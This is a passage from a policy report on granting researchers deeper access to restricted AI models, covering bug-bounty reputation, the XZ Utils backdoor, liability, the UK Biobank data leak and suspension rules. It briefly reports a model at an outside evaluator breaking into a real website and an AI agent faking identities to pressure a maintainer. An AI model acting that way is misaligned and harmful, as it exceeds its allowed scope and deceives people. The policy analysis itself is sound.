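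Earnings are also uneven. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) puts the median researcher's earnings at $13,800 and the top researcher's at about $1.08 million. The median must describe a small active group, because paying half a million people that much would cost nearly $7 billion, and the platform's programmes paid $81 million that year. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) found a similar skew in disclosures on another platform, where the median researcher had disclosed ten flaws and the most productive more than 23,000. None of these figures includes invitations to private programmes, which would be the closest equivalent of promotion to a deeper access tier.

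Researchers can take some of this record elsewhere. Wachs found that 33% of them linked their profile to an outside page, such as LinkedIn or a personal website. The share rose to 59% among those with at least ten reports and 79% among those with at least ten fully disclosed reports. But companies had disclosed only 9% of reports, and they rarely disclose any from private programmes, which members are not allowed to discuss. A researcher who moves up may therefore have less new work to show anyone else. The same would happen with AI models, because developers are most secretive about the deepest access.

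### What XZ Utils shows about a good record

Bounty scores mostly measure skill and useful work. A developer deciding whether to give a researcher deeper access also needs to know whether that person will behave safely with a more dangerous model. A good record doesn't guarantee this, because an attacker can build one on purpose.

That happened at XZ Utils, a free compression library used in many Linux systems. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan won control of it. Jia Tan sent a first, harmless change in October 2021. The lead maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran the project unpaid and was short of time. From April 2022, people the attacker had probably invented emailed complaints about slow progress and called for a new maintainer. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". By December, Jia Tan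 could change the code directly. In February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that ran the software.

Most of Jia Tan's record was real work. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 changes across several projects. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, report that only eight changes to XZ Utils were malicious, all of them in 2024. Much of the rest was documentation and translation, which built credibility without attracting much scrutiny, although Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code competently. Przymus and Durieux conclude that even behaviour that looks suspicious in hindsight is often indistinguishable from that of a keen, honest contributor.

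A clean record is better evidence against carelessness than against a patient attacker. Suppose 1,000 researchers include 100 careless ones, each with a 10% chance of a breach every quarter, and one attacker who behaves perfectly until promoted. After two years, about 43 of the careless researchers would still have clean records (100 × 0.9⁸). So would the attacker, who would now make up a slightly larger share of the people eligible for promotion.

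Promotion also removed a check on Jia Tan's work. Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, found that Jia Tan approved 24 of their own sets of changes without anyone else's review and released the version containing the backdoor without review by other maintainers. An AI developer should therefore keep monitoring researchers after promoting them, most closely in the first weeks of their new access.

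Collin was best placed to notice something wrong, but he was also the person the emails were pressuring. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer outside the project, made the discovery in March 2024 while investigating why logins were using so much processing power. He had at first suspected an ordinary performance problem.

Nealon tested whether contribution records could have given an earlier warning. One search of 20 projects looked for fairly recent arrivals who approved their own changes. Another looked for people who had done a large share of a project's work in a short time. Each search flagged Jia Tan and three innocent people, for a total of five different innocent people across the two searches. Nealon set the thresholds knowing who the attacker was, so a search for the next attacker would probably do worse. One innocent contributor looked more suspicious than Jia Tan, having approved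 43 sets of their own changes, starting after two months compared with Jia Tan's ten.

Since the attack, some software companies have stopped assuming that changes from trusted contributors are safe. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) describes participants at an industry meeting who treat every change as possibly malicious, whoever sends it. Participants at a later government meeting, described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), stressed finding out who had developed and supplied the software. An AI developer can do both by checking people before giving them deeper access and monitoring everyone afterwards, whatever their record.

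### Newcomers with borrowed standing

Three of the five innocent contributors had email addresses at large technology companies, which helped Nealon clear them. That was reasonable, since an employer had presumably checked who they were, but the addresses didn't show how they had behaved on the project. Institutional access gives newcomers the same benefit. The nonprofit's employee had worked there for four months and could use access that colleagues had earned over years.

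Staff turnover makes an institution's record less informative. If a group with six approved users replaces two of them every year, then after three years its record may describe six people who have all left. The institution will still have some of what earned the record, such as the secure facility, the training and the habit of reporting mistakes. These are good reasons to make it eligible for a deeper tier, but weak grounds for admitting a particular newcomer. The newcomer could start one tier lower and work under an experienced colleague, as provisional researchers do under UK accreditation.

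### Fresh checks, vouching and shared records

A developer can guard against both faults by checking each person again before promotion. HackerOne does this with its background check, and some of its requirements continue afterwards. According to Cyber Security News, identity verification lasts 12 months, and researchers who let it lapse can lose access to programmes that require it. Under HackerOne's *Clear Rules of Engagement*, researchers who have passed the background check must also keep up their performance.

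These rules show that repeated checks are practical, but not how many attackers they stop. An identity check would have hindered Jia Tan, who was apparently using a false name, although an attacker with a government's help might have had convincing documents. The check should also fit the new tier. Two years of using a helpful-only model without incident is some evidence that a researcher won't misuse it, but little evidence that they would keep a model's internal workings secret.

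Vouching uses the knowledge of people who have worked with the newcomer. At Synack, a security testing company, members above a certain level can refer others. An ordinary referral gives the applicant priority in the first review, while one from a small group of specially recognised members lets the applicant skip that review. Synack lists no exemption from the background check and no penalty for a bad referral. Willison (2026) describes Vouch, a tool by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto that blocks people from contributing to a software project unless a trusted person has vouched for them. According to its documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, each project decides who can vouch and what the consequences are. Neither scheme therefore provides evidence that penalties make people more careful about whom they vouch for.

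A penalty would probably matter most in doubtful cases. Suppose people who vouch for a newcomer lose a year of access if the newcomer commits a breach. On average, they would lose less than half a day of access by vouching for someone with a 0.1% chance of a breach, but about two and a half weeks if the chance were 5%.

Even so, XZ Utils is a discouraging precedent. Collin had a great deal at stake, had worked with Jia Tan for months, and was still deceived. Sending the supportive emails involved almost no effort or risk, and AI makes such support easier to fake. Scientific American reports that in a UK test an AI agent created false identities and tried to pressure a real software maintainer. Someone vouching for a newcomer they know outside the project would be harder to fool. The innocent contributor who looked more suspicious than Jia Tan had met the former maintainer in person before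 taking over.

If developers shared records, a researcher could earn trust once and use it in several places, as the designers of researcher passports intended. Bug bounties offer some evidence that this can work. Node.js' *HackerOne signal requirement* sets a minimum Signal score of 1.0 for normal reporting, which researchers can earn by helping other organisations. Projects that use Vouch can also combine their lists, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. But Signal measures the quality of reports, so its success as a filter is weak evidence that developers could share useful judgements about safe conduct.

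Shared records would also spread mistakes. An attacker could build one good record and use it with every developer, while a false accusation could shut an honest researcher out everywhere. Developers could reduce the harm by sharing closing reports and details of confirmed breaches but not refusals, which are weak evidence of bad intent. Researchers should be able to check and correct their records before another developer relies on them.

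## Who answers for a breach

A developer has to decide who was responsible for a confirmed breach before putting it on anyone's record. A contract can settle this in advance. Several academic access programmes leave the question open, but OpenAI addressed it in detail in the Participant Addendum that organisations accepted when they applied for Trusted Access for Cyber. In early August 2026, just before the programme became part of Daybreak, the addendum put nearly all the responsibility on the organisation.

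### What OpenAI asked organisations to promise

The organisation promised that everything on its application form was true "in all respects" and that it would report any important change. A false statement counted as a material breach, which normally lets the other side end a contract. The employee who signed the form promised only that the answers were accurate to the best of their knowledge after reasonable checks. An honest mistake would therefore put the organisation in breach but not the employee.

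The organisation could use the models only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work, and could give access only to staff who needed it. It was responsible for everything anyone did with its approved organisation ID, API keys and user accounts. OpenAI made no exception for a stolen key or a disobedient employee. If the organisation knew or reasonably suspected that someone was misusing these credentials, it had to tell OpenAI immediately.

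The most expensive promise was an indemnity, a commitment to cover someone else's losses. If an employee used a cyber model to break into a hospital's network and the hospital sued OpenAI, the employer would have to pay OpenAI's damages and legal fees, and the liability limits in its ordinary contract would not apply. OpenAI exempted government bodies that cannot legally make such a promise, which might include some public universities.

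The indemnity covered only money that OpenAI owed to other people. If a researcher leaked raw reasoning traces to a competitor, OpenAI would bear most of the loss itself and would have to claim for breach of contract instead. OpenAI also kept the right to suspend or end the organisation's access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

Some of this was standard. OpenAI's ordinary customer agreement, in its version for US government buyers, already holds customers responsible for all activity under their accounts and requires prompt notice of unauthorised access (OpenAI, 2026). The addendum mainly added the promises about the application form, the short list of permitted uses and the uncapped indemnity.

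An individual who joins alone has no employer to share responsibility for a breach. OpenAI tells Daybreak users that they are responsible for staying within their approved scope. It could ask the hypothetical independent researcher to sign the same indemnity, but it could collect no more than the researcher owns.

### Liability and the ability to pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed how people behave when they cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. They treat any loss larger than their assets as if it only equalled their assets, so they take too little care and take part in risky activities too often.

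An invented case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a research team could cause $10 million of harm, and the chance of this is 1%. Spending $20,000 on secure computers and supervision would cut the chance to 0.2%. Expected harm would fall from $100,000 to $20,000, so the spending is clearly worthwhile for society. Whether it is worthwhile for the person or institution paying for it depends on how much they could lose:

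saving from care = (1% − 0.2%) × the most they could lose

The last column of the table assumes that investigators can trace only half of all breaches to the party responsible.

| Who is liable | Most they could lose | Saving if investigators trace every breach | Saving if they trace half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution able to pay in full | $10 million | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Small nonprofit | $2 million | $16,000 | $8,000 |
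| Person with savings | $100,000 | $800 | $400 |
| Person who would also lose a career worth $3 million | $3.1 million | $24,800 | $12,400 |

Taking care costs $20,000, which is worth spending only for someone with at least $2.5 million to lose. The institution has far more than that. The person with savings has far less, and the small nonprofit also has too little, so a developer shouldn't assume that any organisation's signature is enough. A developer that relies on an indemnity should ask to see accounts or an insurance policy.

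A researcher with little money in the bank still has a strong reason to be careful if they expect a breach to cost them $3 million in future earnings. But this deterrent fails if the researcher doubts that anyone would trace the breach, or plans to leave the field anyway. The loss of a career also doesn't compensate the people harmed.

Insurance could fill part of the gap. Shavell noted that people with few assets have little reason to buy it, because it would mostly cover losses they could never have paid. The developer would therefore have to require it. In the example, an insurer would need to charge a careful researcher at least $20,000 (0.2% of $10 million), on top of the $20,000 spent on care. If the insurer couldn't tell who was careful, it might charge $100,000, and after paying that, the researcher would have no financial reason to be careful.

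### Making employers liable

The usual legal answer to employees who cannot pay is to make their employers liable. In *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984), Alan Sykes explained that if only the employee is liable, the business escapes part of the cost of the harm it causes and takes too many risks. Making the employer pay corrects this, and it works best when the employer can observe how careful its staff are. Liability gives a university good reason to inspect where the doctoral student stores a model's answers, which it is able to do. It can do much less about a student who secretly intends to plan an attack.

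Employers also have limited power over their staff. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell, in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?* (1993), noted that dismissal is usually the harshest penalty a firm can impose. If the harm is very large, an employee may still be careless even though the firm pays for all of it, so there can be a case for punishing the employee too. The doctoral student will leave in two years, and in the last few months will have little to fear from the university. A personal ban by the developer would still apply in the student's next job.

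Strict liability, which makes an employer pay however careful it was, can discourage it from looking for wrongdoing. Jennifer Arlen made this argument about corporate crime in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Monitoring deters some staff from breaking the rules, but it also uncovers breaches that nobody else would have found, and the firm then has to pay for them.

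Suppose an institution has a 5% chance of a breach in a year, outsiders would discover 20% of breaches, and the institution pays a $1 million penalty for each one discovered. Its expected penalty is $10,000 a year. If it searched its own records and reported what it found, the chance of a breach might fall to 2.5%, but the chance of discovery might rise to 80%. Its expected penalty would then double to $20,000, even though it had halved the chance of a breach.

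The developer could reverse this by charging less for breaches that the institution reports itself. With a 75% reduction, searching would lower the expected penalty to $5,000. OpenAI's addendum offered no such reduction, and OpenAI could respond to a report however it liked. An organisation had to report misuse once it knew of it or reasonably suspected it, so an organisation that had not looked had less to report.

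### Cambridge Analytica and LLaMA

Aleksandr Kogan was a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge when his personality quiz collected data on Facebook users and their friends. He ran the quiz through his own company, which broke Facebook's rules by passing the data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook learned of this in 2015, removed the app and accepted assurances that the data had been deleted. It did not suspend Kogan and the consultancy until March 2018, when newspapers were about to report that the data still existed.

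The penalties had little to do with who had broken the rules. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission required Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive to delete the data and not mislead people about such data again, but fined neither of them. Cambridge Analytica had already collapsed. Facebook, which had granted the access, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle wider charges about its handling of users' privacy. Regulators did not fine the university. Its name may have made Kogan look more trustworthy, but it had not agreed to take responsibility for the quiz. A developer that gives someone access because of their employer should therefore check that the employer has accepted responsibility for that particular work.

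After Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, the company asked websites to remove copies but did not publicly name a leaker or announce a penalty for any researcher or institution. Meta had approved applicants one by one and made them accept a licence, but they all received identical files, so nothing in the copy on BitTorrent identified who had shared it. A developer cannot collect on an indemnity without knowing who owes it. Breaches are easier to trace when the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can record which account made each request.

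### UK Biobank's data for sale

UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, could trace its data. It vets researchers, approves projects and signs contracts with institutions, so its experience in 2026 is the closest recent parallel to a breach of a large AI access scheme. On 14 April an unnamed researcher, presumably in China, emailed to warn that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank checked more than 160 listings and found three that appeared to offer participants' records with names removed, according to its oversight committee's June report (UK Biobank, 2026). It believes nobody bought the data.

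Analysts traced the first listing to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital and the third to one at Tongji Hospital. In both cases the project's lead researcher blamed someone who was not registered on the project but had used a registered colleague's account. One was a postgraduate and the other a temporary employee.

The second listing was harder to explain. Identifiers in a screenshot matched a project run by Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But when Chao-Yang obtained a dataset from the seller, UK Biobank found that the data came from a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. By June, UK Biobank had banned the first two hospitals, although it might reconsider once the investigation ended. It had written to Shanghai Ninth and its collaborators for an explanation, but reported no ban on them.

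In all, UK Biobank banned four hospitals and the investigators involved. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, said in April that the individuals had broken "the contract they signed" and that both they and their institutions had lost access, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China’s Alibaba After Breach* (2026). The hospitals later said that two of the people who took the data were never registered on the projects, so those two had no approved access to lose. A scheme that could punish only approved users could have punished the colleagues whose accounts they used, but not the people who offered the data for sale.

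UK Biobank could reach those people only through their employers or the law. The UK's data protection regulator is looking into whether a third party committed a criminal offence. The hospitals had contracts with UK Biobank and direct authority over the two people, which is the best argument in this case for making institutions answer for breaches. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, similarly argues that secure platforms and audit logs have to be linked to institutional accountability for what happens to the data later.

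The hospitals were also the main source of evidence about who was to blame, and UK Biobank acknowledges that it had little opportunity to verify their accounts. A hospital facing a ban has a reason to blame a junior person with no formal role in the project. The accounts may well be true, but a developer should want its own login records, including the time and location of each session, before accepting such an explanation.

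UK Biobank has extended the same approach to accidents. Researchers sometimes accidentally include participants' data when they publish their analysis code online. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* makes the researcher "and ultimately Institute" responsible for preventing this. Penalties include permanent bans for researchers and legal proceedings against institutions. Automated tools search the main code-sharing sites every day, so UK Biobank doesn't have to rely on researchers to report their own breaches.

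### Everyone else who lost access

The largest group to lose access had done nothing wrong. On 23 April, at the government's request, UK Biobank closed its research platform to everyone. It emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them and cut off analyses that were still running. Some researchers reported that thesis deadlines had been missed or were at risk.

The closure cut off honest researchers because UK Biobank had not yet put a necessary control in place, though it did not intend the closure as a punishment. The platform blocked downloads of the original data files, but had no check to stop a researcher from altering participants' records and exporting them as "results". UK Biobank knew about this gap and was already buying an automated checking system, because checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff.

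The closure also lasted much longer than anyone had told them to expect. In *A message to our participants*, UK Biobank said it planned to limit the size of files researchers could take away and expected to reopen in early May. It later decided it also needed to check the files' contents. On 22 October it was still waiting for official approval to reopen, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The notice for the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) describes a reopening in stages.

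Collins extended all projects by six months to make up for the disruption (*UKB-RAP*, 2026). This is a fair remedy that AI developers could copy when they suspend innocent teams. However, it would not help a student whose funding had run out or a study of a model that the developer had since withdrawn.

Collins also announced that only researchers and institutes that had completed their training, annual reports and deletion of old data would regain access. This could put pressure on many institutions, since about 700 had not confirmed deleting data they had downloaded. It is a much better form of collective pressure than a ban, because an institution can end it by completing a known task. However, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that auditing who deleted their copies comes too late for data already circulating online.

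### Incidents at outside evaluators

Nobody at the two outside evaluators whose tests went wrong in July 2026 appears to have intended harm. OpenAI reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access for a test of their hacking skills, but had not told them exactly how they could use it. At the security company Irregular, a setup mistake connected a supposedly closed test to the internet, and a model broke into a real website that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise.

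Both evaluators halted the affected tests. OpenAI announced no penalty for either, praised their cooperation and promised to review how it agrees on the scope of risky tests and assesses requests for fewer safeguards. That response seems right. The evaluators controlled the test environments, but OpenAI had supplied the models with reduced safeguards and knew a lot about how they behaved. A ban would have removed two experienced testers and discouraged others from reporting breaches.

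A clause like the one in the Participant Addendum would fit these incidents badly, though the two evaluators' own contracts may be different. It would make an organisation responsible for all activity on its credentials, including things that a model did against its instructions. If the website's owner sued OpenAI, the evaluator might have to pay without limit. A small nonprofit could reasonably refuse to test the most dangerous models on those terms, and those are the models that most need outside testing.

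Dividing responsibility according to what each side controls would be fairer. The evaluator would answer for keeping the test environment closed, watching the model and stopping it quickly. The developer would answer for harm caused by behaviour that it knew about and failed to mention. They would still have some arguments about cause, but each would have a reason to fix its own part of the system.

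The incidents also show why "immediately" is a poor deadline for reporting. The AI Security Institute noticed the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but told OpenAI on 3 August. The six-day delay is understandable, since the institute had 19 events to sort through, involving models from two developers, and only two of the events involved OpenAI's model. A developer could ask for a two-line warning within 24 hours and a full account a week or two later. The early warning would matter most when other evaluators might have the same fault.

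METR disclosed two security incidents in August. According to its *Updates*, attackers stole a key to public AI models earlier in the year and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they saw no sensitive information. Although METR was the victim, a rule that holds organisations responsible for all use of their credentials would make it answerable for what a thief did with the key. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave METR deeper access that autumn, so disclosing the incidents did not end its relationships with developers. But the stolen key only gave access to public models, and developers might be less forgiving of a more serious breach.

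### Suspending a whole institution for one person's act

The Biobank case supports briefly suspending a whole institution's access. When the first listing appeared, UK Biobank knew which project the data came from but not who took it. People had apparently used colleagues' accounts, so blocking one account might have left the culprit with several others. A developer that finds a model's answers for sale would face the same uncertainty, and freezing the institution's access for a few days could prevent a second leak.

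Supporters of longer suspensions can argue that the threat makes colleagues watch one another. Someone who might lose their own access has more reason to refuse to lend a password, or to mention that a student is copying files. The institution's managers would also pay more attention to security, which they might otherwise leave to one laboratory.

The threat of suspension, though, is a weaker reason to spend money on care than it seems. In the earlier example, spending $20,000 on care is worthwhile only for someone who stands to lose at least $2.5 million. If a university valued six months of access at $500,000, the threat of losing it would justify only $4,000 of care, so the university would also need to be liable for damages. Suspension alone could be enough for an evaluation nonprofit that might lose most of its income.

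Automatic suspension would also punish institutions for their size. Given the earlier misuse figures, an institution with 200 users would be about 30 times as likely to be suspended as a team of six, even if it supervised its users equally well. Each six-month suspension would take about 100 person-years of access from the 199 users who had done nothing wrong. The threat of suspension would at least encourage institutions to give fewer people access.

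Suspending a whole group over one breach may do the most harm by discouraging people from reporting. UK Biobank's own monitoring missed the listings, and its independent risk expert thought it might never have learned of the sale without the anonymous email. Eleven days later, a second unnamed researcher, also presumed to be in China, reported a different website. Both took some risk to help. If the first researcher used the platform, they lost access nine days after sending the warning. A student who expects a report to cut off their whole department's access and halt their own thesis may decide to say nothing.

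These arguments favour treating the first few days after a breach differently from the later response. The developer could freeze the affected account and project at once, to contain the damage before deciding who was at fault, and widen the freeze to the whole institution only if it can't tell which accounts are safe. It should set an end date, perhaps ten working days away, and give written reasons for any extension.

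A longer suspension should depend on what the institution itself did. If managers tolerated shared accounts, ignored a warning or hid the leak, the institution is at fault, and removing one user would not fix the problem. If the institution followed the agreed rules and reported the breach quickly, the developer should ban the person responsible and let the rest of the staff continue. The institution could still owe compensation under its contract, because paying for harm and losing access serve different purposes.

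UK Biobank did not separate these stages when it dealt with Beijing Chao-Yang and the China-Japan Union Hospital. It banned both while it still could not explain how their project's identifiers had reached the listing, and a minister named them in the House of Lords. UK Biobank can lift the bans if the investigation clears the hospitals, but their names will stay on the parliamentary record. If the public needs to know, a developer should announce that it has frozen access, but it should wait for the findings before naming anyone.

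## Who is left out

A hospital that UK Biobank banned may regain access if the investigation clears it, but many researchers never met the conditions for applying. A developer can count the applications it refuses, but people who read the eligibility rules and give up do not appear in any record.

An institutional rule shuts out the hypothetical independent researcher. It is also hard on small groups, because much of the cost of qualifying is the same whatever the group's size. If a developer's security standard cost $60,000 a year to meet, a three-person nonprofit would pay $20,000 per researcher, while a university with 300 users would pay $200 per user. Small businesses face a similar problem. The law firm Fenwick's briefing *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* warns growing companies that the practical question is whether they can get into a developer's early-access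 programme at all.

Personal checks would let the independent researcher apply, but they exclude other people. If the checking company doesn't accept someone's identity document, that person will fail before anyone looks at their work. A researcher who publishes under a pseudonym has to give it up before their reputation can count. If the developer also wants to see a public record, it will turn away newcomers and people whose best work is confidential, which could include the nonprofit's new employee.

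Project review favours people with time and support staff. Suppose a proposal for a twelve-week study takes 80 hours to write and reviewers approve one in four. Researchers would then spend an average of 320 hours, or eight full-time weeks, writing proposals for each study approved. A university can share that work among salaried staff, but an independent researcher does it unpaid. Some schemes, such as the one under the Digital Services Act, require an institutional affiliation as well as a proposal.

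### Blocked after winning access

Belonging to an institution does not guarantee access either. On 19 September 2026, Lavinda collected the public terms of 15 access routes for academic and nonprofit researchers. Ten offered advanced models or AI computing power, published their terms, and were taking applications or expected to do so again. Two AI-assisted passes then classified these ten programmes with the same codebook, each without access to the other's answers.

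| Finding | Programmes, first pass | Programmes, second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Admits only certain types of institution | 5 | 5 |
| Does not state who is liable for use | 5 | 7 |
| Does not state how long access lasts | 6 | 6 |
| Reports no measure of use or results | 7 | 7 |
| Offers no clear path from award to use without the institution | 8 | 9 |

The last row includes programmes whose terms were merely unclear, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Only one pass found a definite barrier, and in only one programme. The two passes agreed on this question for just five of the ten programmes. Lavinda expected many hidden institutional requirements but found three in total. Most of the programmes offer credits, seats or computing time, so they provide little evidence about access to models with fewer safeguards.

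Lavinda also followed one case, as the researcher involved. Anthropic had awarded Lavinda a 25-seat workspace for a scientific team, and supervised students were to use it with public data. Under the university's policy, staff were to contact the IT department before acquiring even a free AI tool, so Lavinda asked the department whether the planned use was allowed and what approval it needed. The system created a ticket, but after 18 days nobody had given a substantive answer, and the university had still not replied when Lavinda published the study.

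We can't tell from one case how often this happens, and the university may have been working on an answer. But the request was about as easy as such requests get, so the hypothetical doctoral student, who wants a model that can write attacks, could expect to wait longer.

Lavinda recommends that universities publish who decides these requests, what evidence applicants need, how long decisions take and how to appeal. Developers could help by starting a grant's term at first use. Otherwise, if a university takes 60 days to approve the work, a researcher with a 365-day grant loses about a sixth of it. A researcher with one of Anthropic's 182-day grants for high-risk biology would lose a third.

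### Favouring convenient research

A developer that controls access can also exclude a line of research without excluding anyone by name. For *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) studied six AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and interviewed outside researchers. They concluded that developers could favour research that matched their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. Developers that invited outsiders to test models before release did so mainly for risks they already cared about. Companies could also suspend researchers' accounts for testing a model's weaknesses, and few had an adequate appeals process.

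Harrington and Vermeulen also noticed that defining researchers by affiliation can exclude people at groups that campaign as well as do research, because EU law often requires researchers to belong to an organisation whose main goal is research or education. Groups that campaign are more likely to study AI's effects on society, so a rule that looks neutral can exclude much of that field.

Access has deepened since 2024, most obviously through the embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI still chose the four organisations in its pilots and agreed to what each would examine. That doesn't prove favouritism, since the four are among the best qualified, and the 2024 report showed only that developers could favour some research, not how often they did. Developers could settle much of the question by publishing how many applications they receive and accept, by topic and type of applicant.

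### Nationality and government lists

In June 2026 the US government began excluding people for reasons unrelated to their conduct. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released three days earlier, from all foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

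The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same software flaws. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

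OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June to about 20 partners, at the government's request. Accounts differ on whether the government decided who got access. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", but O'Brien reported that the administration had approved them. In July, CNBC's sources said the administration was now deciding who could use the newest models, but a White House official denied that it approved releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). OpenAI did not name the partners at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether they included any safety researchers.

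These particular restrictions were short, and the public versions of both companies' models are widely available again.

| Model | Who could not use it | When general access returned or began | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Everyone, from 12 June | 1 July | Fable 5.2 is open to paying users and developers |
| Mythos 5 | Everyone from 12 June, then everyone outside a set of US organisations from 26 June | Never had general access | Mythos 5.2 is open to vetted organisations |
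| GPT-5.6 Sol | Everyone except about 20 partners, from 26 June | 9 July | Open to the public |

The process behind the lists is less settled. President Trump's executive order of 2 June lets developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but shared it only with participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who the trusted partners were, or whether they could include foreign governments. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

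The White House had still not released its framework for testing AI models by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for its publication in September, and that open-source developers had been largely absent from the preview. Researchers cannot know what evidence to provide to qualify under unpublished criteria. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, had made a similar objection to the Sol list in June: "No law. No process. No oversight."

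Nationality limits cause problems whether a developer trusts individuals, institutions or projects. NIH's 2025 ban depends on where an institution is, so a university can tell in advance whether it qualifies. The June order depended on each person's citizenship, so a thoroughly vetted American university could have kept its access and still had to remove some of its researchers. If 30% of researchers in a field were foreign nationals and teams of six formed without regard to nationality, only about 12% of teams (0.7⁶) would be unaffected.

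With better identity checks, Anthropic could have kept American users connected during the June shutdown. But the checks would also have made it easier to exclude foreigners for longer, because the company would no longer have had to cut off its other customers to comply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's briefing, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. A developer that collects nationality data should keep it separate from its judgement of a researcher's record, so that it can restore access quickly when an order ends.

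### When exclusion is the purpose

Developers can fairly reply that a restricted tier exists to keep most people out. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, which makes it unusually attractive to attackers. The company also blocks some requests to Fable that it believes are harmless, because a wider margin catches more of the dangerous ones. A strict admission rule follows the same reasoning, and developers who adopt one accept that it will refuse some honest applicants.

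Leaving some researchers out may be justified, because a wrongly admitted attacker can harm thousands of people who had no part in the decision, while a refused researcher loses a study. Developers also don't have to offer these tiers, and some might close them if they had to admit everyone with a plausible case. The independent researcher and the nonprofit would then both lose out. OpenAI makes the related point that giving different users different access preserves sensitive defensive work without opening it to everybody.

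This is a strong argument for excluding people for reasons connected to danger, such as insecure storage for the model's answers, but a much weaker one for reasons only loosely related to it. The people who took UK Biobank's data worked or studied at hospitals with signed contracts, while the hypothetical independent researcher has a strong public record. OpenAI objected to the government's list for Sol, saying it kept the best tools from defenders and others who needed them.

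The argument also doesn't explain why half of Lavinda's programmes admit only certain institutions, since most of those programmes offer nothing especially dangerous. A developer with a fixed science budget may reasonably limit free credits to universities, but that is a choice about whom to subsidise, and an independent researcher can still buy the same model. Exclusion does the most damage at tiers like the helpful-only model, which nobody can simply buy and which a capable person with no employer could use well.

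### Hosts and sponsors

The most direct remedy is to have an institution host the independent researcher. The evaluation nonprofit could sign for the researcher, provide its secure facility and supervise the work. This would supply nearly everything the developer finds missing.

The host takes on most of the cost and risk of somebody else's research. Suppose the paperwork takes 40 hours of staff time and supervision takes five hours a week for twelve weeks. At $100 an hour, that comes to $10,000. The earlier liability example gave a careful researcher a 0.2% chance of causing $10 million of harm. With the same odds, an uncapped indemnity adds an expected $20,000. Few nonprofits would take on an expected cost of $30,000 to help a stranger. If the developer capped the host's liability at $500,000, the expected cost of the indemnity would fall to $1,000 and the total to $11,000.

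No reasonable fee would cover the risk that one guest's breach could get the whole nonprofit suspended. The developer should therefore put guests on separate accounts and promise to suspend the host's staff only if the host itself was at fault.

Developers benefit from the research, so they should pay much of the cost of hosting guest researchers, preferably through a common fund. A host that depended on one developer's money might avoid guests who planned to criticise that developer. Hosts would also tend to choose people they already know. The fund could reduce this favouritism by paying for a certain number of places each year and having outsiders select the researchers.

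A fiscal sponsor is an established nonprofit that receives and manages money for a project with no legal organisation of its own. The Federation of American Scientists, which published *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is one such sponsor. Sponsors usually take a share of the grant. A 10% fee on a $50,000 project would be $5,000, which the research funder could include in the award.

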